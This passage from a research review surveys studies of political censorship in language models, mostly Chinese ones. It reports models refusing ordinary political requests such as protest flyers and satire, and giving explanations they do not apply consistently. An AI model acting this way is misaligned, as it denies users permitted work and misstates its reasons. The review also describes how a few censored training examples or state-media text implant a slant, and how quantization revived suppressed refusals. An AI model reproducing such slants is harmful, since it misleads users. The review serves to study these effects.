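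These rates are far higher than those Qiu and colleagues found, and the questions may be why. Many of their 646 topics were fairly mild, whereas *R1dacted* asked directly about Taiwan, Tiananmen Square and President Xi Jinping. A stock passage about Taiwan would also pass a keyword test, because it repeats the word "Taiwan". Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that *R1dacted* tested smaller models derived from R1, with stricter moderation. That seems less likely, because its main results come from R1 itself and the smaller models censored almost nothing. Neither explanation accounts for why every answer in Qiu and colleagues' study came with reasoning about the topic, while the censored answers in *R1dacted* came with none. Neither study gives figures that compare DeepSeek's service with the downloaded R1 on the same questions.

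Naseh and colleagues also gave their 10,030 prompts to other models.

| Model | Share of the prompts censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, because of how the researchers chose the prompts |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% (12.9% stock passages, 0.5% refusals) |
| Six smaller models derived from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B, run locally | 0.13% (13 clear refusals) |

V3 contributed to R1's training, so the difference between the two suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship later. However, the choice of prompts exaggerates this difference, because the researchers kept prompts that R1 censored and left out any that only V3 would have censored.

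DeepSeek made the six smaller models by distillation, which means training an existing small model on a larger model's output, in this case about 800,000 examples. Distillation can pass on censorship through only a few examples. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and did about as well as before on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek's own examples therefore probably contained very few censored answers.

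A company's service can add further censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that web chatbots censored many prompts that the corresponding downloaded models answered. This was especially noticeable for QwQ-32B, which answered nearly everything when run locally but censored much more on Alibaba's official website. The downloaded version of R1, by contrast, was already heavily censored. The researchers could not see how the websites' controls worked.

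### Refusals that skip the reasoning

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined the missing reasoning more closely. They studied the largest of the six distilled models, which has 70 billion parameters, using a program that searches for topics a model will not discuss. The model refused requests about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and China's political system, among other subjects. Meta's Llama model, from which DeepSeek had built it, did not refuse them.

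The model usually opened and immediately closed its reasoning section before refusing. In a balanced set of 300 responses, 96% of the refusals followed this pattern, but only 60% of the responses with the pattern were refusals. If half of the 300 were refusals, about 144 refusals and 96 other responses skipped the reasoning. Those 96 would include short replies to harmless questions and longer passages that matched the Party's positions.

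Skipping the reasoning rarely causes a refusal by itself. When the researchers made the model skip it on 100 harmless questions, the model refused three, including one about types of tea. They take the pattern as a sign that the model has memorised a response, which fits the stock passages in *R1dacted*.

The two studies disagree about how heavily this 70-billion-parameter model is censored. It censored only 0.15% of the prompts in *R1dacted*, about 15 out of 10,030. The results may differ partly because Rager and colleagues were looking for refusals and defined them broadly. They asked the model to write six requests about each topic and then answer them, and they counted a topic as forbidden if the model failed to write or answer the request in at least half the cases. Their list shows which subjects can trigger a refusal but not how often a user would encounter one.

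### A version retrained to answer

The US search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove the censorship, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues found that R1-1776 censored none of its answers to the 10,030 *R1dacted* prompts.

Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's retrained model discussed the sensitive topics at full precision. A compressed version, which stores each parameter in 8 bits to save memory, refused to discuss ten groups of them and gave the stock refusal when asked about Tiananmen Square. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company's public API was running the compressed version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The retraining had apparently suppressed the refusals without fully erasing them, so the small rounding errors from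 compression were enough to bring them back.

Slanted answers may be harder to remove than refusals. *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove content that steers opinion towards the Party's view. Developers can easily count refusals, but to find a slant they have to know what a fair answer would contain.

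### Newer models

Those three studies used models that are now nearly two years old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, began publishing tests of newer ones in September 2025. It compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with four American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American ones, though the absolute numbers were fairly low. On one set of questions, V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

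In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Party talking points CAISI tested, roughly the same as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set since September, so the two sets of scores can't show a trend.

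CAISI describes these results as censorship, but its score measures agreement with the Party's claims. A model that refused every question could therefore look uncensored. CAISI also has a stake in the comparison. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

CAISI's main assessments in 2026 did not update the scores. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds cyberattacks and safeguards against misuse, but not political censorship. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings. He asked whether it would test future Chinese models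 for propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to do this research and publish it "as appropriate".

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) assessed seven Chinese developers in June and concluded that their models' ideological alignment with the Party was deepening. CAISI's results do not show a steady rise in censorship. In December 2025, CAISI still called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, although V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking were newer.

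Pan and Xu had already found that Chinese models refuse political questions more often than foreign models do. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what triggers refusals by giving ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community requests that were identical except for the place or the political content. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request set in China than one set in a foreign or fictional country, a difference that general caution would not produce. The Chinese models also refused more often when a request would help people to organise, even if the activity was peaceful and supported the government.

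This resembles a well-known finding about Chinese social media, where censors have often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could help people organise. The models also refused some criticism that had nothing to do with organising, even though they could tell the two apart. In Chinese, they changed the subject more often than they refused openly. Liu and colleagues found the gap between China and other settings in open-weight models too, but their tests cannot distinguish censorship learned in training from filtering.

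People who use the companies' own chatbots do not necessarily avoid censorship by switching to another language. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders gave three Chinese chatbots more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese brought almost the same refusals and official positions as questions in Mandarin, and DeepSeek refused most often. In CAISI's test, however, Kimi K2 Thinking was much less censored in other languages than in Chinese. The difference could be due to filters on the companies' services or to the choice of models and questions.

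DeepSeek has said little to researchers or reporters about how it censors its answers. It did not respond to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, a July 2026 article about an American company's attempt to retrain Chinese models.

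## Does the censorship come from the law or from training data, and does it spread?

The law is the obvious explanation for the censorship, because the 2023 Measures make Chinese companies responsible for what their chatbots say about politics. Training data could also be a cause, because officials had been censoring the Chinese internet for decades before companies trained chatbots on it. A model trained on censored text could repeat official views, or give little information about a suppressed protest, without anyone at the company intending it.

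If legal pressure is the main cause, Chinese companies' models should refuse far more often than foreign ones in any language, mostly on subjects that officials forbid. Refusals should also have increased after the Measures took effect. If censored training data is the main cause, the language of the question should matter more than the company's home country. An American model trained on the same Chinese websites should show a similar slant, especially in Chinese, and should make more mistakes about events that censors removed from them.

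The two causes overlap, because China's rules also restrict what companies may use as training data.

### Chinese and American models compared

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and others in 2025. They drew the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Each question asked the model to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, but could not complete all 100 at every setting for Baidu's Ernie Bot.

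The results for questions in Chinese were:

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | About 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 0% to 2.4% | 6% to about 10% |
| Two versions of Meta's Llama 2 | 1.3% and 2.8% | Not measured |

Pan and Xu counted a model's answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, and they found three kinds of such answers. Refutations dispute the question, as in one answer that there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Avoidances leave out the main point, as in an answer that described internet censorship as lawful management and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Fabrications contain invented facts, as in an answer that described Liu Xiaobo,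 the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The accuracy results are less clear than the refusal results. In Pan and Xu's supplement, only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek were inaccurate significantly more often than GPT-3.5. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did slightly better than GPT-4, but BaiChuan refused so often that it had fewer chances to be wrong. If its 8% rate of completely inaccurate responses is a share of all responses, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate. Fabrication could also result from censored training data, since a model that has learned little about Liu may guess.

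Pan and Xu's 36% refusal rate for DeepSeek is far above the 1.9% of hard refusals that Qiu and colleagues reported, mainly because the lower figure covers only error messages and blank replies. Pan and Xu also counted short replies with phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". Their questions were also more pointed, often naming a dissident or a crackdown. The two teams may also have tested different versions of DeepSeek.

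Both teams used APIs, so their figures may omit some of the censorship people encounter in the companies' apps. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot suggest a change of subject and then erase the conversation.

### Testing the other explanations

Pan and Xu first compared each model's refusals in Chinese and English. Models refused more often in Chinese, as the training-data explanation predicts. But this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, so language alone cannot explain the results.

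They then looked separately at 30 less-sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and China's domestic violence law, and found that the Chinese and American models differed much less. This makes it unlikely that the Chinese models were simply less capable, or that their developers had made them cautious about every Chinese subject to suit the market.

The 30 questions are weaker evidence against censored training data as the cause. Pan and Xu chose them by checking that information on each subject was available on Baidu, a censored search engine. A model trained on the Chinese internet would therefore have had plenty to learn from on these subjects and perhaps very little on some of the other 115, so both explanations predict fewer refusals on the 30.

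The third comparison is about timing. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was based on a version released before the Measures took effect in August 2023. The American models' refusals changed little over the same period. But ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

The researchers conclude that regulation may be an important cause but that their study does not prove it. They studied existing models and could not compare the same company with and without the law. Censored training data, engineering choices and the market may all contribute.

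There is also some direct evidence of official pressure. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's own account of a 2025 campaign, which said that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. The campaign came too late to explain BaiChuan's answers in 2023, but it shows regulators influencing both training data and filters.

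### Do the models lack the facts?

Several studies show that a model has often learned the answer it refuses to give, so the refusal does not come from a gap left by censored training data. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that six of eight models that answered factual questions in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused those on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

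*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* reports that three newer open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, all scored below 30% for honesty on censored subjects. Their answers became much more truthful when the researchers gave them a text to continue or showed them sample answers first. Neither method adds to what a model has learned, so the models must already have had much of the missing information.

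In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5, which had completed only the first stage of training, until its internal activity on harmless text resembled that of the finished version. The resemblance carried over to other subjects but not to politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure on Llama 2 produced no such difference. This suggests that Qwen's sensitivity to these subjects came from the later training, though the researchers do not claim it was deliberate.

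The American models in Pan and Xu's study are further evidence that censored training data is not the main cause of refusals. Developers of such models also train on text from the Chinese web, yet these models almost never refused. Chinese companies may use more of that text, but training on it does not by itself seem to make a model apologise and decline.

### State media in training data

Censored data has a clearer effect on the slant of answers. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset taken from the web, for long passages that matched these articles.

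About 3.1 million of the dataset's 189 million Chinese documents matched (1.64%), roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

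Companies do not publish the data used to train their commercial models, so the researchers tested indirectly whether it included state media. They gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a share at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The researchers also gave Llama 2, which had seen relatively little Chinese, further training on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two sets had weaker effects. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China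 a democratic country.

This experiment shows that training on state media can slant a model's output, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers advise caution because recently added documents influence a model more.

Waight and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in translation, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. When language models judged the answers instead, the 75.3% rose to 84% with GPT-4o and 88% with Claude Opus. The researchers chose the language, so this is also an experiment, but it cannot show that state media caused the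 difference, because uncensored writing in Chinese may also be more favourable to China than writing in English.

The final part of the study is correlational and covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. The less free a country's press was, the more answers in the local language tended to favour the government, relative to answers in English. Other things that countries with less press freedom have in common could also contribute to the pattern.

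The original models were out of date by publication, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a web page accompanying the paper, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again found more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The new tests exclude questions that a model refused, so they measure only slant. The exclusion matters most for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused more than a fifth of the questions in *Model Audit*.

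DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages, and its answers differed relatively little between them because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. Censored Chinese text alone would not easily produce this result, but a company that had to satisfy Chinese regulators would have reason to shape its model's answers in every language.

### The same question in two scripts

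Chinese and English differ in far more than censorship, which complicates any comparison between them. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) avoided part of this problem by asking seven Western models questions with identical words and grammar in both Simplified characters (standard in mainland China) and Traditional characters (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong).

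When asked in Simplified characters about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, ChatGPT described their festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide. Most of the models expressed stronger opinions, positive or negative, in Traditional characters. Ahmed and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise censored writing. It flagged significantly more of the Simplified answers than the Traditional ones for four of the seven models, but not for either Claude model.

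However, the seven models together refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850 times). Censored text seems to have made the answers blander without making refusals more common. Ahmed and colleagues caution that cultural differences between the places that use each script could also play a part, and some of their comparisons on unrelated subjects showed differences too.

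### Refusals outside China

Russian models also refuse questions about Russian politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models about 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. About 3.3% were refusals. GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates when asked in Russian. They often returned identical stock messages, which suggests that a filter on the service produced them.

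Refusal rates varied widely among the Western models. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often, especially when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. France's Mistral came second. The study gives no evidence that a government ordered these refusals, and Gemini's look more like content moderation. The refusals Noels and colleagues counted also include some replies in which a model said it did not know the person.

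A model that rarely refuses to answer can still omit information. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it often left out praise or accusations that appeared in at least 80% of the answers from the models compared. Most of those models were Western, however, and their answers agreed enough for this test on only a few Chinese figures.

### Requests to criticise governments

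The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies. The Board reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. In March 2026 researchers asked the models, in English and from an internet address in Australia, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the leaders and governments of ten countries. Five of the countries (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against such criticism. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

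The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The report gives both rates for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
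| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some refusals cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing the country's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy. Other refusals cited rules that the models did not apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 said it could not make protest materials about any political figure, but produced a flyer against Donald Trump all five times. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

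The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could be training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. The refusals might also reflect concern for protesters, since a flyer could put someone in Saudi Arabia in danger. The law doesn't easily explain the results for Taiwan, which protects political speech. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive countries. The models did not refuse to give opinions about restrictive governments more often than about permissive ones, so any caution applied mainly to producing critical material.

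Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees, and one of the ten models, Llama 4 Maverick, is Meta's. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research. The published results do not obviously favour Meta, since its model shows one of the larger differences.

### How censorship could cross borders

The best-supported route for the censorship to spread is through products built on Chinese open-weight models. The Oversight Board ran DeepSeek's models on Google's cloud with the extra safety filters turned off, and all 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about China's leaders and institutions were favourable. A foreign company that builds on such a model may pass this slant on to its customers. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a geology chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek also refused to give them travel advice about a section of the Great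 Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao. These examples do not show how often customers encounter censorship, and some Chinese open-weight models censor very little or lose much of their censorship after retraining.

The evidence is strong that state media text gets into training data and that it can slant a small model. The evidence is weaker on how much of the slant in commercial models comes from this text. The researchers say in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments set out to influence foreign models. No government ordered these answers, so they are better described as a side effect of censorship at home. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Chinese speakers abroad are especially exposed, because many avoid mainland news but may use Western chatbots in Chinese.

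The evidence is weakest for companies' caution about foreign laws. It consists mainly of the difference in refusal rates, which some models did not show, and of explanations the models generated. The Oversight Board documents no case of a government requesting any of these refusals. It wants AI companies to publish government requests that affect their models' output, as some social media companies already do for posts.
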